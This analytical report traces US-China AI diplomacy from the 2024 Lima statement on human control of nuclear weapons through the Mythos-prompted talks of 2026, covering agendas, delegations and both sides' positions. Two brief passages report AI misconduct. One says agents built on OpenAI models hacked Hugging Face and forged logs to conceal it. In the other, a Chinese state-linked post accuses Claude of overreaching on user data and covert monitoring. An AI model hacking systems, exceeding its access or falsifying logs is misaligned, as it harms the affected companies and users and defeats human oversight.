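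It is harder to say how much of this reached the presidents. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, links the talks to the Lima statement, as Shanahan does, but both had a stake in them. Washington was also pressing the point openly, and The Japan Times reported the State Department's public appeal to Beijing in May 2024. Before Woodside, experts had told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a point of agreement. Sullivan writes about long negotiations between governments and calls Track 2 valuable but no substitute for them. The unofficial talks probably showed Chinese officials that the subject was safe to discuss and gave them wording that their own experts had already accepted. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can use ideas from such talks while keeping "total deniability".

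### Why it cost neither side much

Neither government had to change its policy. Washington had been committed to human control since 2022, and weeks before Lima it had forbidden its agencies to use AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side would have kept humans in control whatever the other did, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

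The sentence also left out the size of China's arsenal, the nuclear subject Beijing most wanted to avoid. China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where, from "nuclear risk reduction", which tries to prevent mistakes. The agreement was a risk reduction measure and involved no inspections or data sharing. It was an unverifiable promise to continue existing practice, so it carried little risk for a government that suspected American proposals of being traps.

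That makes the year of negotiation look odd. Sullivan attributes part of the delay to Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Accepting it in a bilateral deal with Washington would show that China differed from its partner, and Beijing took a while to accept that diplomatic drawback.

### Useful first step or symbol

Sullivan argued in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", and later described the statement as "a breaking of the seal" on agreements about AI. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits it with easing fears that major powers might automate launch decisions, but says it mattered more as evidence that they could agree on the subject at all. A country that believes, even wrongly, that its rival has handed launch decisions to a machine may prepare its own forces to launch faster, so a public denial can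 help even if nobody can check it.

Meserole hoped that a norm agreed by two rivals would spread to other countries, as he thinks nuclear non-proliferation norms did. There are some signs of this. India declared in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, Pakistan has backed the principle, and Russia told a 2026 treaty conference that human judgment is decisive in its nuclear forces. This does not prove that the Lima statement was the cause, because the United States, Britain and France had been campaigning for the principle since 2022.

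Sceptics note that the statement did not change any weapon or procedure. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) warned within days that it was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. Saltini and Pan object that a promise of human control can make things worse, because governments may believe they have dealt with accidents when they have ruled out only the least likely one. In March 2025, *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons still focused on keeping a human in the loop, although the technology had moved on quickly.

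The sceptics are right that the sentence is weak as a limit on weapons. Its defenders have a better case when they treat it as an opening, but that case depends on further talks. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The presidents did return to human control of AI in autumn 2026, which War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls an echo of the Lima agreement.

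### The Trump administration and the gap in official talks

When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Trump would carry out the agreement, he said he had no assurances. During the transition he advised the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that their view was "far more laissez-faire" and that "they didn't seem particularly interested in it".

Sullivan was defending his own policy, but the administration's actions fit his description. An early executive order called for decisive action to ensure American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged US companies to release open models, which it valued for their geostrategic effect. Washington also rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described the prevailing logic as a "winner-takes-all race".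 Officials who think this way see little value in talks on limits, because they expect any limit to slow the leading country down.

AI also had to compete with trade for attention in US-China talks. In April 2025 Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* suggested an official dialogue on military AI that would build on Lima, and a summit with AI at the top of the agenda. Trump had spoken of visiting China within his first 100 days but did not go until May 2026. In the autumn of 2025 China announced severe new export controls on rare earths, and when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they made a one-year deal to roll back some trade and technology controls.

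The administration let the dialogue with China lapse but kept the nuclear policy. In its report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, a broader commitment than any Biden obtained from Xi. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China likewise called for human control of all relevant weapons systems.

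### China's proposal for a global body

While official talks with Washington were suspended, Beijing proposed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. It unveiled the plan in 2025, and Xi promoted it that November at the APEC summit in South Korea, days after meeting Trump, who had already returned to Washington. Xi said the body could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", Dawn reported. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

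The proposal continued China's position in Geneva, where it wanted global rules with broad support. It would give Beijing a founding role and offer poorer countries a seat, while the United States would be one member among many. Washington had little reason to join, given its view of international regulation. Edelman has heard similar wishes at the United Nations for a single global AI agency, especially from countries that feel they are given AI rules that others write. He doubts that such a body could keep up with the technology and notes that a purely intergovernmental one would normally exclude the companies that build AI.

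A global organisation could not easily replace the bilateral talks. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and no frontier models, so the US and China would still have to deal with questions about either. Chinese experts seemed to agree. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences directly called for reviving the official dialogue, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

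The Trump administration's attitude changed that spring. On 7 April the US company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model to the public. In May, Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the lack of interest he had met during the transition had "all changed in the past few weeks".

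## May 2026: the Beijing summit and the agreement to resume talks

### How a hacking model changed minds in Washington

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the model appeared able to find software flaws and quickly work out how to exploit them, and that most of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, including Apple and Google, so that they could secure their systems first. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* says some unauthorised users reportedly got access anyway.

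The Treasury worried most about banks. Three days after the model came out, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in finance leaders to discuss the threat. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) explained that hackers could use such tools to break into the US financial system, but that companies and government agencies could also use them to strengthen their defences.

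Bessent, the official most publicly alarmed by Mythos, already ran the trade negotiations with China. David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI chief in March, but Bessent had less control over AI policy at home. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash in which Bessent thought the White House's cyber director was moving too slowly. The White House delayed an executive order on the subject again on 21 May, a week after the summit began.

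Worry about American banks was a reason for talks with Beijing because China could soon have a model similar to Mythos. Amodei put Chinese companies six to twelve months behind Mythos, and a US government testing centre put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Geopolitechs. If Chinese companies kept publishing most of their models, a criminal group might be able to download something as capable as Mythos within about a year, however carefully Anthropic guarded the original. Geopolitechs' analyst also saw a commercial motive, because if Washington made US companies test their models before release, they would lose time to Chinese rivals unless Beijing required the same.

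Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to fear that US companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. This fear had some basis, since Anthropic had included no Chinese institution in its programme and had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency, which conducts espionage abroad, was already testing the model.

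Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the quiet discussions before the summit (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The timing fits this account, since a US Treasury official said on 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, that AI would be on the summit agenda. But Trump and Xi had already listed AI as a promising area for cooperation at their meeting in Busan in October 2025, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Mythos seems to have made an existing intention urgent, and it gave the Trump administration a reason to talk that did not sound like the Biden policy it had dropped.

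### Three subjects, reported but not confirmed

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on AI. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* lists three possible subjects named by the Journal's sources: unexpected behaviour by advanced models, autonomous military systems, and non-state actors misusing powerful open-source tools. Bessent was leading on the US side. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had joined discussions about setting up the talks, but Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart.

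Each subject would have required a different kind of negotiation. Unexpected behaviour includes loss of control, which the Chinese delegates in Geneva had reportedly treated as an academic worry. Autonomous weapons would take the two governments well beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, to where, according to the Los Angeles Times, trust is lowest and verification hardest. The governments share an interest in the third subject, since neither wants terrorists to have better tools, but any limit on publishing powerful open models would fall mainly on China, which produces most of them.

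Neither government confirmed the list. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters on 7 May that there was "no information available at this time". A month after the summit, The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) noted that the list of three subjects still came from US media reports.

US officials who briefed reporters on Sunday 10 May were cautious as well. One said that the form and formality of any channel were "yet to be determined". The Los Angeles Times quoted an official as saying that the two countries should establish a channel, while Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quoted an official who wanted to "see if we should" do so. The quotations are otherwise so similar that they probably come from the same remark. If the Axios wording is right, the US government had not yet decided, four days before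 the summit, whether it wanted a channel.

### Bessent's "protocol"

Most of what the US government said about the agreement came from Bessent. In an interview on 14 May, while the presidents were meeting, he said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) also quotes him as saying the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". He did not think the same discussions would be happening if China were that far ahead.

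"Protocol" can mean a formal text attached to a treaty or simply an agreed procedure. CNBC wrote that the two countries had "unveiled" one, but neither government published any text, and The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* noted that nothing was signed. Bessent evidently meant something still to be negotiated. Lawder (2026) of Reuters reported that on 19 May, in his first interview after the summit, Bessent named three protocols with Beijing, on trade, investment and AI, as the summit's most important achievements and said that later negotiations would deal with them.

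In that interview Bessent also said that officials would probably start consulting on AI guardrails "within the next four to eight weeks". The aim was to keep powerful models such as Mythos, or tools from DeepSeek, from spreading to non-state actors. These are different problems, because Anthropic controls who uses Mythos, while a protocol could affect only the models that DeepSeek has not yet published. Bessent did not say whether he wanted China to restrict open releases, which the US government had encouraged American companies to make.

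His public description covered only one of the three subjects in the press reports, leaving out autonomous weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes this omission and argues that aiming the protocol at criminals and terrorists moved the conversation away from what the two states might do to each other. That made the protocol easier for both sides to accept, but also much narrower.

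Bessent also said in the 14 May interview that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and "roll those out to the world", according to another Reuters report by Lawder (2026). An American audience would take this as a promise to stay ahead, but Chinese officials could conclude that Washington had already decided what the best practices were.

### Trump and the White House fact sheet

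Trump was vaguer than his treasury secretary. On the flight home on 15 May he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). Asked what kind, he said "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". A reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump answered, "Could be, yeah." He did not mention a protocol, a dialogue or a date.

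He was also unclear about chips, saying first that the H200 had not come up, and a moment later that it had and that "something could happen on that". The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any.

The White House published its fact sheet on the summit two days later, on 17 May. It does not mention AI, guardrails, a protocol or a dialogue on technology. The only new bodies it names are a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which are two of the three achievements that Bessent singled out. The fact sheet's focus on commerce does not fully explain the omission, because it also covers Iran and North Korea. Since the main US account of the summit left out the AI agreement, anyone who wanted to know the US position had to rely on what Bessent and Trump had said aloud.

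### Beijing's account

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had set out the Chinese position in a Newsweek interview published on 12 May. According to CGTN (2026), he called it "only natural" for the two countries to compete in AI, but wanted a race to the top in which both would "check brakes before setting off". He also said the world did not want an "iron curtain" in AI or attempts at technological enclosure. aisafetychina took the remark about brakes as a sign that Beijing would discuss a wider range of safety issues than those Bessent had raised. The iron curtain remark was almost certainly aimed at export controls, since Beijing had used the same image in November to attack new US chip rules. Xie was in effect offering to discuss safety while repeating the complaint that had dominated the Geneva talks.

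Official confirmation came a week later, at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*. In reply to a question about AI from the state broadcaster CCTV, spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had "constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". He added that the two leading AI powers needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance, for the common welfare of the international community.

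Guo did not mention non-state actors, best practices or a protocol. Putting development beside governance also left room for complaints about chips, much as the phrase "other issues of respective concern" had in 2024. The word "launch" is slightly odd, because the two governments had already opened an AI dialogue in Geneva. The Fudan researchers describe the dialogue as resumed, and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) the presidents only "agreed to hold dialogue". These are different English versions of one spoken answer, so the verb is weak evidence of whether Beijing wanted to start a new forum or to resume the old one.

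The confirmation still mattered because both governments had now said publicly that they would talk. But only the US side had said what the talks would cover, and only in interviews.

### First reactions

AI was a minor subject in much of the early commentary. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* covered trade, Iran and Taiwan but not AI. Most US specialists who did write about it wanted the talks, with conditions. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told Axios that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. She proposed judging the new talks by whether China sent technical experts. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, wanted crisis channels and suggested that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive uses of models like Mythos. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Triolo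 later called access for Chinese institutions "politically radioactive" in the United States, which suggests the idea had little chance.

On the eve of the summit, Singer wrote that a serious conversation had become possible since Geneva because China had begun to do the same technical work. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer wanted the two sides to compare how they run such tests but keep their methods for extracting sensitive data from a model secret.

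In Congress, Republican senator James Lankford supported the administration's approach. According to Semafor, Democrat Andy Kim was open to talks but wanted details, while his fellow Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared that they would lead to theft of intellectual property.

Chinese specialists also asked for a narrow agenda. Xiao Qian of CISS called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined accidents, and a way to communicate about real ones. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima sentence by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed procedures for assessing risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would share methods and incident reports if the United States did too, but would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". aisafetychina dates that comment to 14 May, the same day Bessent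 spoke of rolling out American values to the world.

Specialists on the two sides agreed that the talks should cover a few concrete dangers, but they disagreed more about chips. Singer wanted Washington to reject any trade of chips for safety promises. The Fudan researchers called chips the most easily verified test of whether either side was sincere about the dialogue. If Chinese officials shared this view, another US attempt to keep export controls off the agenda, as in 2024, would look like bad faith to them.

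### What the two governments had not settled

By the evening of 19 May, public statements and press reports left four practical questions open.

| Question | US side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bessent: best practices that keep powerful models from non-state actors. Trump: "standard guardrails" | Development and governance of AI, with no list of subjects |
| Level | No formal announcement; press reports had Bessent leading | Not stated |
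| Lead agency | No formal announcement; apparently the Treasury | Not stated; a vice finance minister had joined the preparations |
| Date | Probably within four to eight weeks | Not stated |

The delegates' rank and lead agency mattered because they would determine what the delegates knew and could promise. A US treasury secretary would normally expect to meet a vice-premier, as Bessent did in the trade talks, but Liao Min ranked well below that. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, there was a rumour by July that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Finance officials, party leaders and AI regulators would each have had a different idea of what the meeting was for.

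Counting from 19 May, Bessent's window ran from 16 June to 14 July, but no official AI dialogue took place in that time. On 21 July Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two countries were planning talks for September, with the exact dates, participants and agenda still undecided.

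## June to September 2026: Chinese requests for clarity about the agenda

Bessent's window for a first meeting closed on 14 July without either government having announced a delegation or a list of subjects. The main US step on AI in the meantime was a domestic executive order, which Trump signed in June, setting up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before their release. His administration had not published the review criteria by early September, according to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), so Chinese officials could not tell how strict the reviews would be.

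### A month but no agenda

*Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report of 21 July, gave the first detailed news of the preparations. It cited five unnamed people, all of whom expected talks in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. Four said Bessent would lead the US side. Three said preparations were at an early stage and officials had yet to settle the agenda, the location and the other participants.

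One source also said that Chinese authorities would discuss AI among themselves for about another month and then decide which officials to send, and from which ministries. According to the source, they wanted real engagement and technical discussion from the Americans rather than political talks. US participants in the Geneva meeting had made almost the same complaint about the Chinese side. Chen does not explain what the source meant by "political", but the source may well have meant US accusations about distillation.

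Analysts told Chen that Beijing had three priorities: Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. No Chinese official confirmed the list, but Beijing had a plausible reason to raise each item. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), Chinese officials feared that someone could use Mythos against their country and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. The voluntary reviews left open whether the US government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Axios had also reported that Washington was considering limits on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

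Beijing was considering its own limits on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models. Either government's restrictions could have cut American companies off from some Chinese models.

All three Chinese priorities concerned what the United States would do. A week before Chen's report, the American specialists MacCarthy and Schonander had argued that the talks should be a modest exchange of technical practices and should leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. Their proposal would have excluded the third Chinese priority and much of the first.

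### Ma Zhaoxu in Washington

Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, visited the United States on 22 and 23 July. On 24 July, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials wanted Washington to clarify what it expected from the AI talks. According to *【ＡＩ】彭博：中國尋求美方明確AI會談討論範圍及成果預期* (2026), a summary of the report by the Hong Kong newswire etnet, Ma went to find out what the talks would cover and what results they might produce, and the Chinese side wanted a clear agenda so that it could decide which officials to send.

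Bloomberg again reported on 31 August that Chinese officials had been seeking clarity in July "in part to decide who to send", so they may also have had other reasons. Their requests do not mean that the Americans refused to answer, that China threatened to stay away, or that Washington had no position.

One of those reasons may have been bargaining, since a government that learns the other side's aims first can prepare its answers without revealing its own. Beijing did have ideas about the format. The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*, a Reuters report from May, quotes a source who said China had itself proposed a formal mechanism led by Bessent and Liao Min, the vice finance minister. Expectations for that pairing were low because neither man's ministry specialises in AI. By July Beijing was apparently reconsidering whom to send.

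The Chinese government did not confirm Bloomberg's story. At a press conference that day, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether Ma had gone partly to seek clarity on the "AI working group", as the reporter called it, so that China could put together the right team. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2026* (2026), Lin referred the reporter to the official account of the visit and added that China was ready to act on the presidents' common understandings on AI. He did not deny the story, but this is weak evidence for it because Chinese spokespeople often decline to address press reports. Chen's report, which had appeared three days earlier, is better support because it also described an open agenda and a Chinese team that had not yet been chosen.

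The official account that Lin mentioned is one paragraph long and does not refer to AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Visits the United States* (2026) lists his meetings with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau, with Ivan Kanapathy, who handled Asia at the National Security Council, and with Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. Ma also met members of Congress. The list includes nobody from the Treasury, although four of Chen's five sources had said its secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the talks. Ma may have had other meetings, but the people on the list could only have told him secondhand what Bessent wanted.

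On 22 July, the day Ma's visit began, Bessent wrote on X that the US could respond with sanctions and "Entity List designations" when Chinese companies' covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft, according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). The Entity List is a US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. On 23 July Trump said that he and Xi would talk about AI again in September, and that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win".

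Some Chinese commentators expected little from the talks. Asia Times (2026) quoted Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, who predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no US concessions on technology or export controls. Chen thought Trump wanted an easy political success before the congressional elections in November. Other commentators said Washington had asked for talks because China was pulling ahead, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July, although Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months earlier.

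### Why a Chinese delegation depends on the agenda

A government choosing delegates for trade talks can start with its trade officials, but it has no equivalent group for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that several agencies in each country share responsibility for frontier AI. Neither country has a settled way to combine technical testing, national security, industrial policy and diplomacy. Beijing therefore needed to know the subjects before it could tell which agencies the talks would involve.

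Those agencies would then have to agree on what to say. Chinese delegates normally present a position that the ministries involved have cleared in advance, and each new subject adds another ministry to consult. A question about releasing models would go first to the Cyberspace Administration, the lead AI regulator. The commerce ministry would want a say on US sanctions, and the foreign ministry on anything that resembled arms control. This helps explain why Chen's source expected a month of internal discussion before Beijing picked anyone.

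Finally, Beijing had to choose someone to lead its side of the talks, with a rank to match Bessent's and enough authority over the agencies to speak for them. This choice also depended on the results the Americans wanted. An official of modest rank can exchange views, but a promise to restrict Chinese companies would need someone who could make several ministries carry it out. Ma's two reported questions, about scope and results, fit these decisions, since Beijing would need to know the scope to decide which ministries to include and the intended results to decide how senior the leader should be.

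Reuters named three possible participants in early September.

| Official | What he oversees | Subjects that would suit him | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng, vice-premier | Trade negotiations with the United States | Distillation, sanctions, chips | AI safety is outside his usual work |
| Ding Xuexiang, member of the Politburo Standing Committee | Coordination of technology, AI and semiconductor policy | Release of frontier models, loss of control, chips | Very senior for a first meeting that might produce nothing |
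| Yin Hejun, science and technology minister | Research policy | Testing methods, shared technical risks | Cannot commit the AI regulator or the commerce ministry |

If the Americans had mainly wanted to talk about distillation, He Lifeng would have been the obvious choice to lead the Chinese side, because Bessent was threatening economic penalties and He already negotiated with him on such matters. If they had instead asked China to control the release of its strongest models, the request would have involved the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and the companies. Ding coordinated policy across that whole field, so he could have given an answer that they would all follow. A meeting about how to test models for dangerous abilities would have suited Yin and his American counterpart, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Reuters' source mentioned Yin and Kratsios only as possible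 attendees, not as leaders.

None of the three ran the armed forces. Press reports in May had included autonomous weapons among the subjects, but a serious discussion of them would have needed the defence ministry, so Beijing was probably not preparing for one.

China could instead have sent a mixed delegation, as it had in Geneva, where diplomats led and the technical ministries took part as what Geopolitechs calls supporting agencies. If Beijing did want technical talks, asking about the agenda first was a sensible way to avoid repeating that meeting's argument over export controls.

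The agenda cannot fully explain why He Lifeng led the Chinese side when the two governments met in New York in September. Reuters had described him as Bessent's counterpart under diplomatic protocol, which would have favored him whatever the subjects were, and he was already due to negotiate trade with Bessent before the summit. The agenda probably mattered more for the choice of specialists to accompany him.

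### A call about trade

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke with He Lifeng by video for more than an hour on 30 July to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent told Axios (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*) that he had pressed for Chinese deliveries of rare earths and purchases of US farm products, and that they had also discussed the new trade and investment boards. According to MLex's *China raises concerns over trade curbs in talks with US counterparts* (2026), He Lifeng expressed serious concern about recent US trade restrictions, and both sides agreed to communicate more.

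Neither account lists AI among the subjects of the call, although Bessent had counted it among the main achievements of the Beijing summit. The officials may have discussed AI without mentioning it in their statements. The call was a chance to settle the agenda directly with He, the most senior Chinese official whom Reuters' source would later name as a possible leader of the AI talks alongside Ding, but there is no sign that either side used it.

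Relations were getting worse while Chinese officials waited for an AI agenda. In the week of the call, the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters on security grounds. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that China had taken its own measures to pressure US companies, and that further escalation would have consequences.

### Conditions from a state-linked account

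On Sunday 30 August Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published a post with the title "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg reported it the next day as China's conditions for the talks. Three of its demands concerned the dialogue:

- Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.
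- The two sides must separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition.
- All the participants must draw that line together.

It is unclear what "the same" in the first demand is being compared with. Reuters understood the post to mean that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models, which fits the post's argument. The author accused the US government of having "repeatedly retreated" from its duty to police AI and of trying to turn its own idea of safety into rules for the whole world. On this view, American talk of control was a way to make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define.

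Much of the post attacked Anthropic's model Claude, accusing it of overstepping limits on users' data and covertly monitoring users. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. The company had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to gain access to Claude.

Bloomberg says officials frequently use the account to signal policy thinking. Its demands therefore carry more weight than those of a newspaper columnist such as Chen Xia, but less than those of a ministry spokesman, whose statements commit the government. Officials can let the account state a hard position, watch how Washington reacts, and drop the position later without contradicting their own statements.

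There is good evidence that the post's complaint reflected official Chinese concerns. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. In July, the analysts who spoke to Chen had listed control of future releases as a Chinese priority.

The evidence that Beijing meant the complaint as a precondition is much weaker. Lin Jian had set no conditions on 24 July. Three people told Reuters in early September that Chinese officials kept stressing in preparatory meetings that the talks were important, and regarded the talks as a major result of the coming summit. The United States then made no visible change to its rules, which remained voluntary, but the Chinese side still came to New York about three weeks after the post. The conditions look like an opening negotiating position.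 Beijing could also say it had kept to them, since it never said whether it counted the New York meeting as "substantive".

The same week, China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a subject the Chinese delegates in Geneva had reportedly found academic.

### American ideas and a denial

Reuters reported the proposed US agenda in early September, citing one source. Washington wanted the two countries to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI together. It had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. It was worried that a Chinese company would soon build a model as capable as Mythos, and it planned to complain about distillation.

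Recent incidents had made the first idea less hypothetical. OpenAI and outside researchers had just disclosed that in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and tried to hide it by forging logs. If a government sees hundreds of foreign agents breaking into a domestic company, it needs to find out quickly whether someone sent them.

Self-policing suited a US administration that had no binding rules for its own laboratories, because it could propose the idea without new legislation. The idea was harder to reconcile with Yuyuantantian's objection to an order partly defined by American companies. Chinese laboratories also answer to Chinese regulators and would probably need official permission before sending security information to an American rival. Reuters did not report how Beijing had responded.

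Unlike joint monitoring, which would require something of both countries, resolving the complaint about distillation would require only China to change its behavior. Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying from Anthropic's model Fable to build its model K3. A Chinese delegation that had asked for technical rather than political talks was unlikely to welcome this complaint on the agenda.

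Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who helps lead an unofficial Track 2 dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese contacts on the American proposals, according to Reuters' source. US and Chinese officials also met briefly. Kratsios called his meeting with Yin Hejun at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina "great", while Bessent described his exchanges on AI with Chinese officials that week as "limited".

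At the same summit, China signed the Carolina Principles, a US-backed agreement to discourage new AI-specific laws. Only days earlier, Yuyuantantian had criticised Washington for regulating too little. Beijing may have seen no contradiction, since it could support light regulation in general and still demand equal rules for frontier models.

In one version of the Reuters report, a Treasury spokesperson said that no meeting was planned. In another, a White House official said "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid ...". Reuters' sources had cautioned that the agenda and participants were not yet settled, so the officials may have meant only that nobody had fixed a date. The sources were nearly right, because Bessent and He discussed AI in New York around 20 September as part of a round of trade talks.

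### The subjects each side was reported to want

The table lists what the press and analysts reported up to the eve of the summit. The US column relies mainly on a single source cited by Reuters, and the Chinese column relies mostly on analysts. Some of the last entries come from AP's *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, published just after the New York meeting.

| Subject | United States | China |
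|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks directed by AI | Joint monitoring; laboratories share information | Interest in sharing information about AI and cyber incidents, according to Samm Sacks |
| Mythos and later US models | Voluntary reviews at home; no reported wish to negotiate | A priority, according to analysts |
| Open-weight models | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Whether Washington will restrict Chinese ones |
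| Distillation | A complaint to raise | No reported wish to discuss it |
| Loss of control | "Avoiding shared risks", in Kratsios's words | The regulator's public warning; Sun Chenghao of CISS saw room for cooperation |
| Chip export controls | Probably off the table, according to a consultant | What China "truly cares about", according to Chen Xia |

Cyberattacks are the only subject on which both columns include possible joint action by the two governments. Both governments also had infrastructure to protect. Sun told AP that Chinese policy documents identify finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as exposed to frontier AI. In New York, Bessent built on this overlap by proposing that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents.

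## Why US expectations were hard to read

By mid-September 2026 Chinese officials had heard several accounts of what Washington wanted from the AI talks, most of them from Bessent. In May he wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. In July he threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distillation. On 8 September he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) quoted him in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* as open to talks on "avoiding shared risks".

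At least five explanations are possible for the confusion and for China's request for clarity that July. The request may have been a routine step in choosing a delegation. Washington may not have decided what it wanted, or may have had no agency able to decide. It may have stayed vague on purpose to strengthen its bargaining position. Beijing may have suspected a scheme to hold China back and asked questions to delay committing itself. More than one of these can be true, but each predicts different behaviour from the two governments.

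### A routine request

Ma Zhaoxu reportedly asked about scope and results about two months before the meeting, which left time for the month of internal discussion that Chen had reported. His questions were practical and came early enough to be useful, which is consistent with Chinese officials asking only because they had a delegation to choose.

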